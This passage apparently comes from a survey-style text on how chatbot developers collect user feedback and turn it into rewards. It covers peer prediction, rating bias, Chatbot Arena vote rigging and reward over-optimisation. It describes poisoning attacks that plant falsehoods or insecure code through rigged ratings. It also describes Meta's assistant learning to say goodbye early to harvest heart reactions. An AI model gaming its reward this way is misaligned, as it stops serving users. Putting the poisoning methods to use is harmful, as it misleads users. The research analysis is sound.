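These methods are a poor fit for the ordinary users of a chatbot. The company doesn't choose what they ask, so it cannot slip in a question whose answer it knows, and it can hardly make them judge the same answers twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, who belong to the same research group, suggest generating the two answers in a side-by-side choice with two different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer in a share μ of cases, then a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, picks it with probability

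½ + η(μ − ½).

Suppose a fully attentive user picks the stronger of two models 70% of the time, and a user who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from past choices, and the developer trains only on the choices of attentive users. In numerical experiments, this filtering improved the trained model.

The method needs a long record for each user, because someone who clicks at random ten times has about a 17% chance of picking the stronger model at least seven times. It also works best when μ is known and the same for everyone. A user with unusual needs who sincerely prefers the weaker model's answers will look careless, and the developer will discard her ratings.

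### Paying raters for agreement

Peer prediction pays a rater according to how her answers relate to other raters' answers, so nobody has to know which answer is right. If two raters were paid whenever they agreed, both could press "good" every time. A common remedy is to add a point when two raters give the same verdict on an item, and subtract one when the first rater's verdict on that item matches the second rater's verdict on a different item.

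Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good, and two honest raters each judge 90% of them correctly, with independent errors. They agree on the same item with probability

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82,

and on different items half the time, so each earns 0.32 points on average. A rater who guesses agrees with her peer half the time in both cases and earns zero. So does a rater who always says "good", since her verdicts match her peer's equally often on the same item and on different ones.

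The calculation assumes that the other raters are honest and that only the quality of the answer makes their verdicts coincide. Collusion breaks both assumptions. Suppose the raters agree to call an answer good whenever it is longer than 200 words, which is true of half the answers. Their verdicts then match on every item they share and on half of the different ones, so they earn 0.5 points each without reading the answers. The same thing may happen without collusion if tired raters all fall back on length, and the company would then be consistently measuring length instead of quality. An honest rater with unusual tastes earns less than her colleagues because few of them share her opinions.

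The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If *x* is the share of people who gave an answer and *y* is the average share they predicted for it, the main part of the payment is

log(*x* / *y*).

Suppose 40% of raters call a reply condescending, but raters had predicted, on average, that 25% would. Each rater who called it condescending scores log(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47. The other 60% each score log(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22, because the average prediction for their answer was 75%. A second part of the payment rewards accurate predictions.

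This scoring method favours honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A rater who finds a reply condescending will expect more people to agree with her than other raters expect. She should therefore think that the group as a whole underestimates how common her view is, and that her true opinion will score best. The argument assumes a large group of people who start with the same beliefs and update them in the same rational way, and tired raters may not meet these conditions. They also have to make a forecast for every item. Raters can still collude by all giving one answer while predicting that hardly anyone will choose it. They lose points for the bad prediction, but gain more than they lose if predictions carry less weight than answers.

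Both ideas are older than chatbots built on large language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents them as ways to get honest judgements for RLHF when no correct answer is immediately available. It also considers raters who misreport to steer the model, perhaps for ideological reasons. According to the survey, training methods that remove the incentive to misreport can make the final model worse.

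Recent work has tackled a more practical weakness. Most peer-prediction schemes make honesty the best strategy on average, but a rater may not care about the average. If only scores above 80 earn a bonus, she might prefer a risky strategy that averages 60 and sometimes reaches 90 to an honest one that reliably scores 70. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, therefore set a stricter standard. For every threshold *t* and every other strategy, they require

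P(honest score ≥ *t*) ≥ P(other score ≥ *t*).

If a payment scheme meets this standard, a rater who prefers more money to less has no reason to gamble. None of the existing schemes examined met it without strong assumptions. A new scheme does when raters choose between two options, which would cover thumbs ratings.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) tests a similar idea for full rankings. In each trial of its experiment with real preferences, the researchers drew 25 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and calculated what each person would earn for agreeing with the others. The observed rankings earned more than random ones, as the theory predicts. Random rankings are easy to beat, though, and the comparison did not include raters who settle on a ranking in advance. The researchers also had to assume that the people in the sushi data had answered honestly.

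Researchers have also applied peer prediction to AI models, for which the payment is a score or a training reward. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), several models answer the same question, and another model, which may be weaker, acts as the judge. The judge estimates how likely one model, the target, is to give its answer. It then reads a second model's answer and estimates again. The second model scores

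log P(target's answer | its own answer) − log P(target's answer),

so raising the judge's estimate from 0.2 to 0.5 earns 0.92. The judge has its own score for making faithful estimates. The scheme relies on the idea that honest and informative answers help to predict what others will say. That is an attractive property when models know more than the people or systems checking them. But models that learned from much the same text may share misconceptions, and a shared misconception also helps to predict what another model will say.

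### When employers reward the use of AI

An employer that wants its staff to use an AI assistant more may set usage targets or publish a ranking of the heaviest users. This changes the implicit feedback that the assistant's developer receives, even though nobody is paying for ratings. An employee who opens the assistant because her manager counts sessions leaves the same record as a colleague who finds it useful.

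In an invented example, a firm's programmers see 1,000 suggestions a week from a coding assistant. They accept 300 and delete 30 of those within a week. The firm then announces it will rank teams by how many suggestions they accept. Acceptances rise to 500, but the programmers now delete 215 of those within a week. The acceptance rate has risen from 30% to 50%, but the number of suggestions they keep has only risen from 270 to 285, so most of the extra acceptances are a response to the ranking.

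The developer may see only the higher acceptance rate, since it can't see the ranking inside its customer's office. Programmers now soon reverse 43% of their acceptances, up from 10%. If the developer treats every acceptance as approval, training on them teaches the model to repeat suggestions that people accepted only to raise their count. Explicit ratings may also become less reliable, because a team leader whose bonus depends on adoption has a reason to discourage complaints.

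A developer can look for this by comparing acceptances with a measure the target doesn't cover, such as whether the accepted code is still there a week later. This check stops working if the firm starts ranking teams by how much of that code survives, because programmers then have a reason to leave bad code in place.

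## Whose feedback is counted, and who manipulates it

Few users rate anything, and those who do are not a random sample. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of the messages Meta's AI assistant sends receive a Love reaction. These reactions are more common when people bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or get help with personal writing. Someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce probably reads the answer and leaves without reacting.

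The company has to decide how to label the 99.9% of messages that get no heart. Meta's team labelled them 0, so a correct conversion that nobody reacted to gets the same label as an insult. The team also oversampled messages with hearts, which make up 100,000 of its million training examples but would make up only about 1,000 of a random million. This gives the reward model more hearts to learn from, but they still come from the sort of people and conversations that produce hearts.

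A low response rate also means that a few people can decide a comparison between versions. In Meta's A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts, and the baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million. A version trained partly on hearts received 9.7% more, or about 97 extra hearts per million prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 187 extra hearts. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, and one user may send dozens of hearts.

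### Correcting for who answers

Suppose people have 10,000 conversations with a chatbot. In 8,000, they want help with a task, and they rate 0.5% of these. The other 2,000 are emotional conversations, and they rate 3% of those. The company receives 40 ratings of task conversations and 60 of emotional ones, so emotional conversations make up 20% of all conversations but 60% of ratings.

This imbalance can decide which version the company releases. The table compares two versions that have the same traffic and the same response rates.

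| | Ratings per version | Approval of version A | Approval of version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 | 80% | 70% |
| Emotional talks | 60 | 60% | 80% |
| **All ratings, counted equally** | **100** | **68%** | **76%** |
| **All ratings, weighted by use** | **100** | **76%** | **72%** |

Version B wins if every rating counts the same, although it is worse at what people do most. The company can correct for this by giving each rating the weight

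share of use / share of ratings.

A task rating then has a weight of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, an emotional one has a weight of 0.2 / 0.6 = ⅓, and version A comes out ahead.

The correction has a price. Since the result now depends heavily on 40 task ratings, it is about as uncertain as if the company had 60 equally weighted ratings instead of 100. Statisticians call this the effective sample size, and for weights *w* they usually estimate it as

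(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 100² / (40 × 2² + 60 × (⅓)²) = 60.

Meta does something similar for its AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company selects conversations for training. Meta removes those that fail privacy and safety checks, thins out near-duplicates, and then adjusts the proportions of languages, regions, purposes and conversation lengths to match either real traffic or a mix the team has chosen. For example, at least 10% of the sample must be opening exchanges, because first impressions matter to the product. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample, so the fans of a very popular character count for less than their share of use.

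A sample can also become unbalanced by accident. Developers often train on the prompts a model handles worst, which they can find by looking for low average scores from the reward model. At Meta, longer conversations scored lower regardless of quality, so this method would have included four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. The team instead chose prompts for which the model's attempts received widely varying scores.

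At Meta, the ratio of positive to negative ratings varied greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore learn to recognise the kind of use and predict its usual rating, while learning little about which answers are good. Matching the amount of data from each use by adding or removing ratings in proportion doesn't prevent this, because the ratio within each use stays the same.

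Weighting also fails when the people who rate differ from the silent users in the same group. In the table, 32 of the 40 task ratings for version A, or 80%, are positive. The company would get the same ratings if only half of all task users were satisfied, and satisfied users rated 0.8% of their conversations while dissatisfied ones rated 0.2%. The 4,000 conversations in each half would then produce 4,000 × 0.8% = 32 positive ratings and 4,000 × 0.2% = 8 negative ones. Doubling the weight of all 40 ratings would still leave approval at 80%.

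In general, if a share *p* of a group is satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at rates *r*₊ and *r*₋, the company observes an approval rate of

*p r*₊ / (*p r*₊ + (1 − *p*) *r*₋).

The company can't work out *p* from this because it doesn't know the two response rates. It can still tell which of two versions satisfies more people if each rate is the same for both versions. The rates may well differ if one version invites reactions, for instance by ending every answer with a warm goodbye. To find out about silent users, the company has to pick some of their conversations at random and either ask the users about them, though many won't reply, or pay raters to judge the answers.

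### People who want different things

Some groups of users get worse replies because the reward model gives high scores to replies that don't suit them. Meta's characters sometimes replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, or added unrequested English translations. Nie and colleagues found that the reward model scored English replies to Hindi prompts more highly than Hindi ones. A likely cause is that it had been trained mostly on English examples. Further training against that reward would have made the problem worse.

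The team collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model and also trained the chat model on new examples based on real failures. On a test set of difficult cases, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%. Because the cases were difficult, the 75% doesn't show how common the problem was among Hindi users. The team applied both remedies together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Ratings alone might have taken a long time to reveal the problem, because people who keep getting answers in the wrong language may stop using the product and then send no feedback.

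Even if everybody rated, a single reward model would have to average people who disagree. Imagine that one group supplies 60% of the ratings and prefers a blunt answer to a gentle one 80% of the time, while a second group supplies the other 40% and prefers the blunt answer only 10% of the time. Overall, the blunt answer wins

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%

of comparisons. To the reward model this looks like near-indifference, although both groups have strong preferences. Training that pushes the reward as high as possible may still make the chatbot blunt with everyone, unless the conversation reveals which group the user belongs to. If the two groups supplied equal numbers of ratings, the blunt answer would win only 45% of comparisons and the chatbot would become gentle. The group that is keener on pressing buttons gets its way.

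Paid raters disagree too. In another experiment at Meta, three annotators judged each pair of answers taken from user traffic. Training raised one kind of reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three agreed. On a test that included pairs they disagreed about and used one randomly chosen annotator's verdict as the correct answer, accuracy rose from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. Nie and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to noise in single verdicts and recommend testing on unanimous pairs. But some of that noise may be differences in taste, and a company that tests only on unanimous pairs won't learn how well its model serves people with minority tastes.

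### How few false ratings it takes

When few honest users respond, a small group can have a large influence. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 honest users rate its answers and 60 of them approve. If 20 coordinated users then press thumbs-down, their votes make up a sixth of the 120 ratings, and approval falls from 60% to 50%. If all 10,000 honest users had rated in the same proportions, the same 20 votes would have lowered approval only to 59.9%.

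Weighting can make this worse, because raising the weight of quiet users' ratings also gives more influence to anyone who pretends to be one of them. In the earlier example, honest users supplied 40 ratings of tasks, but tasks had 80% of the weight. If the 20 false ratings all concern tasks, they make up a third of the ratings in that group and about 27% of the weighted total.

Ratings can do harm without being coordinated. Some of Meta's users rewarded unsafe answers, and Han and colleagues tried to remove those examples with a simple safety classifier. The filtering only slightly reduced the reward model's bias against safe answers, so they kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward during training. The safety reward may offset a general preference for unsafe answers, but it is unlikely to penalize a false statement about a share price.

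Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether dishonest ratings could plant false statements in a model. They simulated an attacker with no more access than an ordinary user, who can choose requests and rate the replies but cannot write them. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a chosen falsehood, then approves the replies that contain it. If the developer later trains on these ratings, the training reinforces the falsehood.

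The researchers trained an open model with seven billion parameters on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of which came from the attacker. One planted claim described an animal that doesn't exist. Given that claim and a true statement, the model chose the claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Random guessing would give 50%, so the 51% suggests that the model had lost its preference for the true statement without gaining one for the false claim. The attack worked better with fake financial news. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and 80.7% afterwards.

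The attack still worked when honest feedback far outnumbered the attacker's. When the researchers mixed 100 planted examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the fake news 73% of the time. They suggest that the planted examples all train the model in the same direction on one subject, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do little to counteract them. Large companies can train on far more than 10,000 examples, and the experiment doesn't show whether the result would hold for them.

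The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words, as chatbots normally do. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, its answers about the invented animal and the financial news still followed its earlier training, even when the attacker had supplied 40% of the examples. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them planted, it repeated the false claims in 16% of its answers. Insecure code was easier to plant. After training on the usual 200 planted examples, the model used an unsafe setting in 60% of the programs it wrote. The researchers think this is because the model could already write such code and only had to do it more often, whereas a new fact has to displace what it learned before.

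The training method also mattered. Most of these results come from a method that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. With a method that learns from pairs of answers, the effect on multiple-choice answers was only 11%. Hillel and colleagues describe the two as comparable, but 11% looks small next to 51% or 65%.

These tests did not include any commercial systems, and companies may have filters that would stop the attack. A standard test of general knowledge would probably not reveal the attack, since the model's score hardly changed. A developer would do better to look for many ratings from few accounts on the same narrow subject, and to limit how much any one account can contribute.

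### Votes on public rankings

Some user feedback is public, which gives companies a reason to influence it. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The operator, Arena, uses the votes to rank the models. A high position is valuable publicity, and developers use the ranking to evaluate new models.

The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a score and estimates all the scores together from the votes. On Arena's scale, a model with score *A* should beat a model with score *B* with probability

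1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%. Many places in the ranking can therefore depend on differences that users would hardly notice.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top places. They estimated how much each vote mattered, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the scores. In past Chatbot Arena data, removing 0.003% of the votes, about two out of around 50,000, was enough to change the leader. This shows that the top two models were so close that their order meant very little. It isn't evidence that anyone cheated, and removing two votes at random would almost certainly make no difference.

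The MT-bench ranking was more robust, and Huang and colleagues think this is because it uses expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts. Rankings based on AI judgments were generally about as fragile as those based on human votes.

An attacker would add votes rather than remove them. Voting for one's own model whenever it appears is inefficient, because with more than 190 models on the site, a given model would appear in only about 1% of comparisons. According to earlier research, moving up a single place this way would take over 10,000 interactions. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient method. Because the ranking method estimates all scores together, a vote between two other models can also slightly change the position of the attacker's model. An attacker who can recognise the anonymous models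 from their answers can therefore use almost every vote.

The researchers tested this on a copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million past votes, to avoid disturbing the real one. A few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's position. In one demonstration, rigging lifted a small model called Phi-3-small by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes lifted it by one. As partial protection, Arena looks for bots and unusual voting patterns, and discards votes when an answer reveals which model wrote it. Min and colleagues warned Arena of the threat in September 2024. They evaluated several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones.

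### Entering many versions and publishing one

A company can also improve its ranking without false votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the main ranking in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

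Publishing the best of several scores overstates quality even if the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. The researchers showed this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. The best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average.

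Arena replied that the two scores were within the expected statistical noise. That is true, but a company that can enter many versions benefits from this noise. Arena's stronger objection is to the size of the benefit, which Singh and colleagues estimated with a simulation. Their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. According to Arena, these figures depend on how much variation between versions the researchers assumed. Arena puts the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would make a model win about 51.6% of the time against an equally strong one.

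Arena also points out that the advantage fades as new people vote on the released model, because their votes played no part in choosing it. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. By Arena's own estimate, that would remove only part of the advantage. If a score combined 3,000 votes from testing with 2,000 fresh ones, about 7 of the 11 points would remain when Arena removed the provisional mark.

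Fresh votes cannot remove an advantage that comes from real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, each slightly better on different tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though the margins of error overlap. Arena sees no problem with this, arguing that a good test should help a company find its best model. That defence is fair if the site's visitors want the same things as the company's customers, but if they don't, private testing helps the company choose the version that pleases the visitors.

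The two sides also disagree about whether access to private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues describe it as an undisclosed policy that benefited a few preferred companies, and found no academic laboratories using it during the period they studied. Arena says it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may enter as many versions as Arena's systems can handle, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Larger companies would use such a policy more anyway, because they build more models.

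Arena also said its rules prevent companies from reporting their highest score from testing, because it publishes only the score of the model they release. The blogger Simon Willison found this unsatisfying. A company can still release whichever version scored highest and leave the other scores unpublished, which hides how many versions it tested.

Private testing also gives companies data, since every comparison supplies a prompt from a real person. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, received 29.7% between them. Arena objected that open models' share was 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the researchers. Much of this dispute is about definitions, because the researchers' estimate of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%,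 close to Arena's figure. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest companies often make several of those models.

Chatbot Arena data can be valuable to a company that trains on it. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much in the real ranking. The training had only limited benefits on other tasks, which suggests that the model had mainly become better at the kind of prompt that visitors to the site submit.

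## How reactions become a training reward

After a company has collected reactions and decided how much each should count, it has to turn them into a number that training can increase. Meta has published detailed accounts of how it did this in two projects. In one, it trained its assistant, Meta AI, on heart reactions. In the other, it built 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters and decided not to train directly on what users clicked.

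### Predicting a heart

For their method, Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback, Han and colleagues looked for a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Hearts were more strongly linked to retention than thumbs-up were. Users whose first-day share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The calculation adjusted for how many prompts and images people had requested that day, but it couldn't adjust for temperament. People who take to chatbots easily may both send more hearts and come back, regardless of how the model responds.

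The team then trained a reward model with eight billion parameters to predict hearts. It reads up to ten turns of a conversation *x* and the answer *y*, and estimates the probability *p* that the answer will get a heart. If *s* is 1 for an answer that got one and 0 for an answer that didn't, the loss on that example is

L = −[*s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*)].

Training lowers the average loss. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that the user will react to an answer with a heart. If the user sent one, the loss is −log 0.1 = 2.30, and if not, it is −log 0.9 = 0.11. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses, so the model gets the lowest average loss by matching the frequencies in its training data.

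Those frequencies were not the real ones, because Meta had oversampled hearts from 0.1% to 10%. That made the odds of a heart 1 to 9 in the training data instead of 1 to 999, or 111 times higher. If Meta sampled at random within each label, a score of 0.5, which means even odds in the training data, corresponds to real odds of 1 to 111, a probability of about 0.9%. For any score *p*,

real probability = *p* / (*p* + 111(1 − *p*)).

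A higher score always gives a higher real probability in this formula, so the order of the answers doesn't change. Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026) show in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* that this holds for any two labels, provided that only their proportions change. Liu (2026) found much the same on five public datasets in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*. Discarding examples of the common label until both labels were equally common raised the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 0.052 to 0.186, but the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one, a standard measure of ranking, fell only from 0.850 to 0.839.

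Ranking is enough for an assistant that picks the best of four answers, but an advertising system needs accurate probabilities because it multiplies the chance of a click by the click's value to decide what to bid. Changing the proportion of clicks in the training data distorts those probabilities. *Regularized Adversarial Sampling and Deep Time-aware Attention for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2019) describes this problem and corrects the estimates using the real proportions. If a click is worth $2 and its real probability is 0.9%, the advertiser should bid up to 1.8 cents, but an uncorrected estimate of 50% would justify bidding $1.

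The correction fails when the sampling changes what the examples look like as well as how many there are. Liu found that it didn't work for SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial positive examples by blending real ones. Meta would have had a similar problem if, say, it had taken most of its extra hearts from one country. The model might then have learned to score that country's style of conversation more highly, which could have made the ranking wrong too.

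Scores that rank answers correctly can still rank versions wrongly, because a company compares versions by their average scores. Suppose version A gives two answers that each score 0.5, while version B gives one that scores 0.9 and one that scores 0.05. Version A has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.475. After correction, version B ranks higher, with an average probability of a heart of 3.8% against 0.9% for version A.

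Meta did use average scores to compare versions, apparently successfully. Han and colleagues scored ten candidate models on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the averages with changes in the rate of heart reactions in past A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation. They concluded that Meta could use the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks of accuracy, helpfulness and safety. However, Meta had not directly trained any of these ten models to get heart reactions, so the correlation doesn't show that the score stays reliable for models trained that way.

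The reward model was good at recognising the kind of message people send hearts to. On 5,000 later conversations, a message with a heart outscored one without 85% of the time. But the model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it often gave its highest scores to warm, emotional farewells.

### Training the assistant to win hearts

The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model using three reward models. The helpfulness and safety models were trained on expert annotators' comparisons of answers, and the Love model on users' heart reactions. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The safety prompts, for example, were requests designed to provoke harmful answers. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At the highest setting, Love made up about 23% of the total weight.

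Meta then randomly assigned users to the three resulting versions. The table combines the A/B test with offline tests of the same models.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per prompt, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average Love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
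| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 280 more hearts per million prompts (95% confidence interval: 187 to 374). The Love score had risen by 18% and 33%, so it ranked the two gains correctly but somewhat overstated both. The baseline's average score of 2.2% is about 22 times the real heart rate, as one might expect from a scoring model trained on so many extra hearts.

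Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 16% in the aggressive version, but a percentage means little for a score with no natural zero. The gap between two scores is easier to interpret. If helpfulness scores work like an uncorrected version of Chatbot Arena's ratings, where a gap corresponds to a chance of winning, then the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that the baseline's answer would win about 56% of comparisons. Against the moderate version, it would win about 52%.

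The safety results are harder to explain. Safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points when Meta added the Love reward, but tripling its weight didn't raise them further. The Love model's bias against valid refusals would push the assistant towards answering requests it should decline, though the separate safety reward may have limited this effect. The assistant refused slightly fewer acceptable requests in both versions, which is an improvement, but the same drop can occur when a model refuses fewer requests of every kind.

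Most visibly, answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to close conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In some conversations, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

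In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. If that ratio held in the A/B test, the extra goodbyes would explain only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. The assistant's broader tendency to end conversations may explain more, because Meta counted hearts per prompt. A user who sends one heart at the end of a ten-message chat produces a rate of 10%. If the assistant ends the chat after eight messages, the rate rises to 12.5%, though the user is no happier. Counting hearts per person would remove this effect.

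Han and colleagues limited the problem by giving the Love reward a smaller weight, and the moderate version didn't repeat its goodbyes in the same way. They also suggest counting the Love reward only when an answer scores well for helpfulness. In a weighted sum, a high Love score can make up for a low helpfulness score, and a minimum helpfulness score would prevent this. But this only works if the helpfulness model gives a premature goodbye a low score.

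### When more optimisation makes a model worse

A learned reward can be a good guide at first, but as training continues it can keep rising while the thing it was meant to measure levels off or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it in a simulation, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. A six-billion-parameter reward model took the place of people and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against a smaller model's score, and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the truth.

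They needed a measure of how far optimisation had gone, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model π and the original π₀:

*D* = E[log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))].

The average is over the trained model's answers. *D* is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the trained model favours answers that the original would rarely have given. With *d* = √*D*, the gain in the true score was approximately

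*d*(α − β*d*) for picking the best of *n* answers, and *d*(α − β log *d*) for RL.

Here α describes the early progress and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The researchers fitted both to the data. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the true gain from picking the best of *n* answers peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5 and falls to zero by *d* = 5.

Picking the best of *n* answers moves a model by *D* = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For *n* = 4 that is 0.64, or *d* = 0.8, well short of the peak in this example. Reaching the peak in a single selection would require picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Meta's assistant chose among only four answers at a time, but small movements could add up over thousands of training steps.

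Part of the shortfall comes from random error in the reward. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and both follow a normal distribution. When a developer selects answers for a high score, the share of the improvement that is real is on average

Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)).

If noise varies as much as quality, half of the apparent gain is real. Results are then disappointing but still improve, because the real half keeps growing. They get worse only if something else happens, such as training pushing the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of length, which may correlate with quality among ordinary answers but not among extremely long ones.

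The assistant's goodbyes fit a different part of their analysis. The end of a conversation prompts both goodbyes and hearts, so an assistant that says goodbye earlier is imitating a sign of user satisfaction without making users any more satisfied.

Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the original model, as both Meta teams did. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, in that it didn't raise the true score the model could reach at a given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model follow a similar curve, and that correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

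More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much true reward a developer can gain from *M* comparisons within a limit *K* on the KL divergence. The gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*).

A developer with plenty of data is optimising too cautiously if *K* is the smaller term, but if log *M* is smaller, further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

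The researchers tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model (70 billion parameters) in place of people. It fitted the best results far better than a straight line or a square root of *M* did. With the smallest reward model, though, it was statistically indistinguishable from a plain logarithm, so the formula's square root is less certain than the slow growth. Real users may also behave differently from a model with fixed preferences. Neither simulation tests what happens if people approve of the wrong things, because the large model's score is correct by definition.

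Collecting fresh feedback after each round of training should help too, because the reward model can then learn about the new kinds of answer. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting RL into *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the true score. Splitting the training doesn't remove the loss from random noise.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Meta's CharacterFlywheel repeated rounds like these. Nie and colleagues used it to build 15 versions of the characters' model, the first seven before the public launch in July 2024. They wanted to increase engagement, which is a total of what a person does over days or weeks. Training can't directly trace that total back to single answers, so Meta used reward models as a substitute.

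Each round began with conversations from the latest version. Trained annotators chose the more engaging of two answers and rewrote poor ones. Meta trained reward models on their choices. Several language models then wrote candidate answers to real users' prompts, and Meta kept the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt if its score passed a threshold. The next version learned first by imitating these and other examples, and then by reinforcement learning on the annotators' preferences. If it did well in offline tests, Meta tried it on users for a week, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old one.

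The main reward model gives each answer a score *r*. When annotators choose answer *y*₁ over *y*₂ in conversation *x*, its loss is

L = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, it is 1.31. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, which depends only on the difference between them. The scores can therefore be used to compare answers to the same prompt, but not reliably to compare answers to different prompts. Meta also trained a second reward model that takes both answers as input together, and used it as a check, since a trick that raises the score from one model may not work on the other.

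Users rarely supply such pairs, because a person who sends a heart has normally seen only one answer. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping just one answer from each pair in a public dataset, labelled good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on full pairs. The gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. This suggests that what hearts measure is a bigger problem than the lack of pairs, although users' hearts are much noisier than the labels in that experiment.

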